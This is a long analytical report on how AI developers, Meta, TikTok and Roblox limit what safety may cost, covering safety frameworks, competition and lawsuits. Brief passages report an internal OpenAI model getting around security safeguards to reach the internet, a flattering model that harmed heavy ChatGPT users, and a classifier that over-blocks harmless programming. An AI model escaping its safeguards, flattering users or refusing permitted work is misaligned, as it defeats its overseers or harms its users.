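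Roblox also hoped to recover the loss by using the age data to match players of similar ages and to attract more adults, who bring in over 50% more per user than minors in the United States. It had more than $6 billion in cash and investments, so it could afford to wait. It could hardly have excluded minors as Character.AI did, since they made up about 73% of the users who had completed an age check. The benefit to children is harder to judge from Roblox's disclosures. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has asked the company to assess the results of the checks, according to Roblox's published response.

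### Do companies accept larger losses under pressure?

No source reports a written limit on losses from safety measures for Roblox, Character.AI, OpenAI's personality changes or Meta's chatbots, so none of these cases shows a company breaking its own limit.

Executives can accept much larger losses than a safety team can, as Roblox's executives did. This is partly because they can compare a safeguard's cost with the cost of doing nothing instead of with a fixed limit. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, and without it the company has a 10% chance of losing $300 million in court. The expected loss is $30 million, so the safeguard looks too expensive. If new evidence raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss becomes $150 million and the safeguard looks worth the money, even though it protects users no better than before.

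The evidence that companies will accept a large, lasting loss is weaker. Character.AI gave up users who may have cost the company more than they paid, Meta suspended a minor product for teenagers, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o when few people still used it. Only Roblox disclosed a large loss to its main business, and it expected to win the users back.

Outside pressure can also work against safety. Customers who complained about GPT-5 persuaded OpenAI to bring back a more flattering model. Some of the people most harmed by flattery had been talking to ChatGPT for hours every day, so a chatbot maker can't rely on its most devoted users to tell it when a model has become too agreeable.

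## Do AI companies' own safety policies limit what safety may cost?

None of the leading AI developers' safety frameworks sets a maximum for the money, computing or delay that a safeguard may require. As written, the frameworks put no limit on cost, because each developer promises to hold back a model with dangerous abilities until its safeguards work. If the model would earn $100 million a week and the safeguards take six weeks longer than planned, the developer loses $600 million in sales by keeping its promise. If the safeguards never work, it loses everything the model would have earned.

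Developers have since qualified these promises, mostly by making them depend on what competitors do.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

In September 2023 Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

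Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some planned safeguards, including security strong enough to resist most state hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

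Anthropic gives a fuller reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

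Anthropic's promises now depend on its competitive situation. Most of these promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that can replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
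| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with an equally capable model has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. But it has not committed either way in the situation in the last row, where a pause would hurt it most.

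The third row comes closest to a cost ceiling. Suppose a competitor introduces a monitor that takes up 5% of its computing. Anthropic has promised to try to match it if an equally good monitor would take up no more than 5% of Anthropic's own computing. If it would take up 15%, the promise doesn't apply, however much harm the monitor would prevent. Anthropic may still adopt the monitor, so the condition doesn't limit its spending.

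Anthropic must also publish its reasoning about competitors if it thinks AI risk across the industry is high but justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve. The rules make it harder for Anthropic to use this argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk the board may accept.

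In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outside observers had concluded that Anthropic broke its commitments. He added that many now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans."

### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI had introduced its own exception a year earlier, in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), dated 15 April. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026)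 said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If its safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a competitor's stop 60%, OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the change adds little risk, since attackers can already use the competitor's model. Other developers could then point to OpenAI's model to justify weakening their own safeguards. The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful condition, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it.

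Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compares itself with competitors as part of its ordinary assessments. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable partly by looking at other public models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them, since thieves can target the least secure company.

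Google DeepMind also wants safeguards to be "proportionate" to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This is the most direct reference to cost in its framework, but the company has not said how much innovation it would give up to avoid a given risk, or whether safety should take priority in a close case. Britain's workplace safety regulator also weighs cost against risk, but it requires a safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the updated framework an improvement, partly because it adds thresholds for less severe dangers, but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

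Meta published its current framework, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). In it, Meta commits to deploying a dangerous model only after putting safeguards in place and validating them. Meta compares each new model with similar ones from other developers, and may re-evaluate safeguards as "industry practices evolve", which could mean strengthening or weakening them.

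Meta's revision also removed a loophole. Meta's thresholds used to depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could have stayed below them because a competitor's unprotected model offered the same help. They now depend on whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, which it can do even if other models would help as much.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes xAI among twelve developers with published policies. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to release models only if they answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. This target limits danger but sets no minimum or maximum for what xAI spends to meet it.

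### Why a company can afford less alone

A developer that adopts a costly safeguard alone loses money in two ways. The safeguard makes its product slower, more expensive or less capable, so customers use it less. Some customers also switch to competitors that have not adopted the safeguard. If all developers adopt it, the second loss disappears.

Let c be the performance that a developer gives up for safety, in percentage points, and r the performance that its competitor gives up. The developer's lost revenue is roughly

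L = ac + b(c − r)

where a is the loss per point when both give up the same amount, and b is the extra loss for each point of difference between them. If the developer is willing to lose M, the most performance it can give up is

c = (M + br) / (a + b)

Suppose a developer is willing to lose $600 million, where a is $100 million and b is $500 million. If its competitor gives up nothing, the developer can afford to give up one point. If the competitor gives up three points, it can afford to give up 3.5, and if the competitor will match whatever it does, it can afford six. The developer is willing to lose the same amount in all three cases, but it can give up six times as much when the competitor matches it as when the competitor gives up nothing.

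Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more pessimistic argument about a race to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The first company to deploy such an AI wins 100 and the second gets nothing. There is a 20% chance that the AI causes a catastrophe, which costs each company 1,000 whoever built it. On average, deploying first is worth

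0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

while waiting for the competitor to deploy is worth

−0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Each company therefore deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. A worse catastrophe would not deter them, because it would lower both results equally and deploying would still be better by 80. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

The effect depends on the competitor being certain to deploy. Suppose instead that if one company waits, there is a chance q that the other waits too and nobody loses anything. Waiting is then worth −200 × (1 − q), which is better than −120 if q is above 40%. The threshold falls to 20% if each company would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe. So even a moderate chance that competitors will wait in response can make waiting worthwhile.

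Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that competitors will speed up by default. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which companies choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, unlike in today's market, where several developers sell similar models. He proposes making developers liable for catastrophes or requiring the winner to share the prize.

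### What happened when labs held back

The competitive argument predicts that labs will hold back mainly when they are ahead, and only briefly when they are not.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting such flaws. That lead gave Anthropic less reason to fear that customers would find an equally capable model elsewhere. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards.

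The Mythos case therefore fits the argument, but it is weak evidence about the written policy. Version 3.4 does not list cyberattacks among its dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic appears to have used its own judgment in restricting the model. The restriction may also have publicized the model's power. Scientific American reports that some researchers are wary of such announcements, especially since Anthropic called for the option of an industry-wide pause days after filing confidentially to go public.

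*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of human extinction, will not slow the race. OpenAI delayed training after an incident much smaller than a disaster, but a temporary delay at one lab does not show that the race as a whole slowed.

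Anthropic held back again in November, this time without a recent incident or a clear lead. It postponed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

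Anthropic had probably not promised to delay a release when its competitors were so close. Its decision to delay is evidence against the prediction that it would do nothing that interfered much with its business plans. The delay may not have cost shareholders anything, however. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have reacted to unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

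Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a company acting alone. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, although he calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow.

Competition can also encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which safe practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei is describing his own company,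 but Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in an otherwise critical essay, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic sometimes does good things "at substantial cost".

Competitors are probably most likely to copy safety practices that are cheap and easy to see, such as publishing risk reports. A competitor gains less by copying a six-week delay, because it can win customers while the other company waits. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

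### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

A company can also set a minimum for the resources it gives to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%. Tan cites the resignations as evidence that leading labs were putting speed ahead of safety.

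Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledge would have been weaker than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled every year, that fifth would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. It was also unclear whether the team would get a fifth of the 2023 capacity throughout the four years or a fifth in total, spread across them. A pledge of a share of current capacity, reported every quarter, would be much easier to check.

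A lab could give its alignment researchers a fifth of its chips and still reject every safeguard that slowed its chatbot, so a minimum for research spending does not replace a rule about products. But a minimum does protect long-term research from managers who need the same chips for the next launch. A danger threshold doesn't provide that protection until a model is nearly ready.

Anthropic has recently made a similar commitment of staff rather than chips. Nolan reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has not promised to keep any minimum share of its staff on that work.

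### Sharing the cost

If companies can adopt more safety measures when their competitors do too, the obvious remedy is for all of them to adopt the measures at once. Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire auditors before they know all the standards.

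The accord probably evens out only small costs between companies. An audit costs far less than a six-week delay, and a company that already has a safety team gives up little by agreeing to have one. Auditors could still make larger commitments more credible, for example by checking how much computing power a lab gives its safety researchers, which outsiders could not check at OpenAI in 2023.

Agreeing on a delay carries a legal risk that agreeing on an audit mostly avoids. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. A joint delay would do this deliberately, since it spares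 each company the loss of customers, b(c − r), by leaving those customers no better product to switch to. However, the subscribers would have to show that the executives made an agreement, and executives who separately say that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily made one.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of sharing test results or methods for blocking attacks, but a company would still take a risk if it agreed with competitors on when to release a model.

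A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid that problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other. OpenAI argued in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Amodei has asked Congress for legal limits on the whole industry.

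An American law might still leave foreign developers free to continue. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would need leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that verification would be harder than in arms control, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

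## How do courts and regulators treat a company that limits the cost of safety?

Courts and regulators generally let a company consider what a safeguard costs, but they expect the company to weigh that cost against the harm the safeguard would prevent. A company that follows a cost ceiling weighs the cost against its revenue instead, so it may reject a safeguard that the law requires. A written record of the ceiling can then help a plaintiff or regulator show that the company did so knowingly.

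### How the law weighs cost

The best-known American test of negligence comes from a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident without it, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

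B < P × L

Hand decided that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours.

The hypothetical platform's measure C would have cost $50 million and spared 25,000 people from scams. If each person would have lost $3,000, P × L is $75 million, which exceeds the $50 million burden (B), so rejecting C would be negligent under Hand's formula even though C exceeded the platform's ceiling. If each would have lost $1,000, P × L is $25 million, and the platform could reject C even if it fit under the ceiling. Juries rarely do this arithmetic and mostly decide what a reasonable company would have done. A court might also refuse to count revenue from fraudsters as a burden, which would make B much smaller.

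European law takes cost into account when defining a platform's duty. Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the serious risks they identify. Under the Act's preamble, proportionality depends on a platform's economic capacity and on avoiding unnecessary restrictions on its users. A platform can therefore object that a measure would block a lot of lawful speech. But Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, could hardly argue that it could afford to spend or lose only 0.15% of it. Because a measure must also be effective, a platform would struggle to defend a cheap one that barely works, such as a prompt that cuts teenagers' use by 92 seconds a day.

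Britain's Online Safety Act requires "proportionate" measures against illegal content. Proportionality depends in particular on the provider's size and capacity and on how likely and severe the harm is, according to its own risk assessment. The Act separately requires the largest services to prevent fraudulent paid ads. For that duty, proportionality depends on the severity of the harm and on how much control the service has over where ads appear. Meta has a great deal of control because it runs the auctions that place its ads.

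Neither statute sets a percentage of revenue that is enough to spend on safety, and neither is as strict as the gross disproportion test in British workplace safety law. Both allow a company to use a cost ceiling for planning, provided it still adopts the measures that the risk requires.

### What Ford's Pinto memo was about

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* is the standard warning about putting comparisons of safety's costs and benefits in writing. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that result in 1981.

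In 1973, Ford's staff wrote a memo for the federal car safety regulator, which had proposed a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The memo estimated the costs and benefits to society for 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. It includes an $11 figure, but it does not support the popular story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for burn victims than to spend $11 a car on fixing the Pinto. The memo did not deal with rear-end collisions or estimate what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits.

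The memo put the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires at

180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

and the cost at

12,500,000 × $11 = $137.5 million

On these numbers, Hand's formula would not require the change. The value of $200,000 per death came from the regulator. The US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million, roughly nine times as much after adjusting for inflation. At that value, preventing the deaths alone would have justified the cost.

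The appeal court relied on other evidence. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable at around 20 miles an hour, and witnesses testified that improvements would have cost a few dollars each. A 1971 financial review had recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protection to the fuel tanks of Ford's cars. The court concluded that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The famous memo has been widely misread, but an internal cost comparison did help to justify the punitive damages, because other evidence showed that Ford knew about the danger and could have reduced it cheaply.

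### Lawsuits that use Meta's documents

The Consumer Federation of America's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed in Washington, DC, in April, cites Meta's 0.15% limit in paragraph 45. The federation, an association of more than 200 non-profit organisations, argues that Meta misled users by saying it "aggressively fights fraud and scams" while restricting the team that vetted advertisers. It does not argue that 0.15% was too low. A company that announced its limit would be much less exposed to this claim.

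The federation is suing on behalf of everyone in Washington with a Facebook account and wants at least $1,500 per violation. If 90,000 account holders had one violation each, they would be owed $135 million, which is the most Meta allowed the team to cost the company worldwide in half a year.

Parts of the complaint are one-sided. It presents the limit as an established fact and omits Meta's reply that the figure came from a revenue projection. It also understates the significance of Meta's removal of 134 million scam ads in 2025 by comparing them with the 15 billion that users see each day. The 15 billion figure counts every time an ad is shown, and one ad can be shown thousands of times.

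The federation also calls Meta's conduct unfair, arguing that users cannot avoid the ads, suffer substantial harm and get no benefit that makes up for it. The unfairness test also weighs harm against benefits, but the benefits must go to consumers, so Meta could not defend a limit on the cost of safety by pointing to the revenue the limit saved.

Several governments have brought similar cases. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, seeking penalties and the return of improper profits, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta* (2025). Santa Clara County sued over the "guardrails" in May 2026, seeking penalties and money back for victims, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026). BLB&G is one of three law firms working for the county, which collect fees only if it wins.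 The county also makes a more serious accusation, quoted in Quartz (2026), that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to hit revenue targets. It makes that claim "on information and belief", which means its lawyers believe it but do not have direct proof.

On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scams, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state is seeking a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

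The federation, Santa Clara and Rhode Island all draw on the documents that Reuters described, so their complaints do not independently confirm that the limit was binding. If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand Meta's records and question the managers who used the figure, which could establish what happened when the team approached the 0.15% limit.

### Section 230 and the terms of service

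Meta's main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the law protects the company's decisions about which ads to remove, even if it knew an ad was fraudulent. If that is right, a leaked ceiling would do little to help plaintiffs, because it is mainly evidence of knowledge and motive. The federation replied that Section 230 does not give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

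Courts have made an exception to Section 230 for a company's own promises. Christopher Calise said he lost about $49 on a car-engine kit advertised on Facebook. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Class-Action Over Scam Ads* reported that a judge dismissed his case under Section 230. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let his contract claims against Meta proceed, because a company that makes an enforceable promise has a duty to keep it whether or not it is a publisher.

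The exact wording of Meta's terms therefore matters. The federation quoted them as saying that Meta "will take appropriate action" against harmful conduct, but Meta answered that the version cited says "may". The terms also state that Meta does not guarantee that its products will always be safe. They require users to bring disputes in California, so Meta argues that the federation cannot sue on their behalf in Washington. Meta adds that its spokesman made the claim about fighting scams aggressively to Reuters, and that users were unlikely to see it while using Facebook.

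Facebook users who lost money to fake ads are making a related argument in the Ninth Circuit. They contend that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads", according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Meta responds that it never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports. Meta reads its line about "appropriate action" as a warning that it may remove what users post. This is a good answer to anyone who expects Meta to catch every scam, but a weaker one to the complaint that it left up ads it could have removed. Still, if Meta promised only that it "may" act, it did not promise much.

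Meta has won most of the recent rulings on scam ads, though not always because of Section 230. But in March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case over fake investment ads because investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). If Meta's tools helped write an ad, Meta may be partly responsible for its content. American Banker put the investors' losses at more than $300 million and reported that the judge allowed claims for negligence and aiding and abetting fraud.

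In June, however, a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams of this kind, because federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Two more cases, over nearly $30 million in losses, failed for the same reason, at least for now, Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports. The same month, MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reported that another federal judge had thrown out a case over fraudsters' property ads. In August, a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a case brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

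The securities rulings should have little effect on the lawsuits by Santa Clara and Rhode Island, because those suits were brought under consumer protection law and cover scams of all kinds. None of the reported rulings depended on the 0.15% limit.

### Trials over harm to children

Plaintiffs have done better in cases about children, partly because these plaintiffs blame the platforms' design as well as what other people post. In March 2026, Meta lost a $375 million child safety verdict in New Mexico, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). TikTok had settled with the plaintiff before trial. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta failed to get a new trial, and AP (2026) reported in July that the company had appealed.

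Meta also tried to use Section 230 to stop the federal cases before trial. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled that it could not hear Meta's appeal yet, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not protect a company from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). About 2,400 cases could continue, and the court left open whether Section 230 would eventually defeat them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

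The states' trial began the following week in Oakland, California. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. He said Meta would make no money from people who stepped away from its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record. Meta settled with 47 states before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, so the jury never decided how much weight to give such evidence.

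Reports of the settlement amount differ slightly. Ortutay gives $17 billion, and Novak Jones gives $16.68 billion in *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). The Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion, which is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or 57 times what a 0.15% limit would allow in a year.

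The safety terms may cost Meta more than the money it has agreed to pay. For five years, children will be limited to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with compulsory pauses and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check whether the measures work. TikTok revisited a tool if it cut teenagers' time by more than 10%, but Meta has accepted a fixed limit regardless of how much it reduces their time. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, Meta's limit falls to 60 minutes on each platform and lasts ten years. The states seem to have recognised that Meta can accept a tighter limit if teenagers cannot move to a competitor.

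The cases that quote TikTok's limits, including Kentucky's and Hawai‘i's, use them much as the Consumer Federation uses Meta's. If a company advertises a screen-time tool to parents but tells staff not to let it reduce use by much, that instruction is evidence that the advertising was misleading.

### What would change a company's calculation?

Suppose a company earns R from a harmful line of business and expects to pay a penalty F with probability q. Purely as a matter of money, it gains by carrying on if

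R > q × F

This is why a $1 billion fine does little to deter a company that earns $7 billion a year from high-risk scam ads.

Penalties charged per violation can be far larger. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury had counted 43,899,720 violations at up to $5,000 each, which could have come to $219 billion. The judge's figure was about $570 per violation. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (ABC News, 2026) links the case to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, so the case was not about a limit on safety spending. But a company can no longer assume that a small state will impose only a small fine. Meta's chief legal officer said the ruling made it "all but impossible to do business"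 there. A penalty that large can also backfire if the company leaves the state or spends years appealing instead of fixing the problem.

Making platforms repay victims' losses ties the penalty more closely to the harm than a fine does. Suppose a scammer pays a platform $100 for ads and takes $300 from victims. If the platform has to repay more than a third of the losses, it loses money on the scammer. It then has a financial reason to remove the ads, whatever fine a regulator sets, and a limit on how much revenue a safety measure may cost would lose the company money if it blocked the removal.

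The European Parliament and EU governments agreed on a limited version of this in November 2025, as part of new payment rules. Banks will have to refund customers who fall for criminals posing as their bank. A platform will have to repay the bank if it failed to remove fraudulent content that somebody had reported to it. If such reports covered only a tenth of the losses in the example, the platform would repay $30 and keep $70. The rule gives platforms a strong reason to act on reports, but less reason to look for scams themselves. In Britain, banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into transferring money within the country since October 2024, up to £85,000, and the platforms where many of the scams begin do not contribute.

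Meta's staff estimated that liability rules in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, more than its yearly revenue from high-risk scam ads. Such rules could therefore lead Meta to reverse a decision that ordinary fines had not changed.

A forced withdrawal stops all of a product's sales, even if the missing safeguard would have cost little. Export controls that the US Commerce Department imposed on 12 June 2026 kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market for 19 days, or about 5.2% of a year. If sales are steady, a safeguard that costs 1% of annual sales pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a withdrawal by more than 19 percentage points. A short suspension is therefore a limited financial threat, unless customers leave for good or the company expects the next one to last longer.

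The order also shows the risk of encouraging too much caution, because the classifier that helped Anthropic get its models back interrupts harmless programming more often. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the government's approach a licensing system in practice. If companies do not know what will trigger a withdrawal, they cannot compare the expected cost of a withdrawal with the cost of a safeguard, and may block whatever officials are likely to notice.

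### Do lawsuits teach companies to write less down?

After reading the complaints against Meta and TikTok, a lawyer might well advise clients not to write "guardrail" next to a revenue figure. Research on juries supports that advice. In a 2000 study by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it. Placing a higher value on human life in the analysis did not protect the company. Jurors may have thought it worse to accept deaths knowingly than to overlook them. But a company that skips the analysis to avoid punishment will make worse decisions.

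Companies change how they keep records because of lawsuits. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Google had advised employees as early as 2008 to be careful about what they wrote, and had let many internal chats be deleted automatically after a day. In Epic Games' case over Google's app store, which Google lost in December 2023, the judge found that Google had failed to keep chats it should have preserved, and he let the jury assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

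Meta's lawyers have been accused of advising researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages containing that advice. Meta called the discussions routine and said it had not destroyed any research.

An unwritten limit is probably worse for users than a written one. Without a written limit, managers could still reject a safeguard in a meeting because it cost too much, as seems to have happened informally at several platforms. Staff would then have no number to design a safeguard around and no document to challenge, and outsiders would find it harder to learn what had happened.

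Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they can do little about documents that nobody wrote. Disclosure rules can require companies to write them. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess their risks every year, keep the supporting documents for at least three years and publish a version of the results. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform that departs from the official codes of practice to record which measures it did not adopt and what it did instead. But a company can comply with either law without stating how much revenue it would give up for safety, and the EU lets platforms remove confidential information from what they publish.

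Investor disclosures are unlikely to reveal such a limit. American companies often treat amounts below about 5% of a relevant total as too small to matter to shareholders, and a limit of 0.15% is far below that threshold, although the Securities and Exchange Commission warns companies not to rely on the percentage alone.

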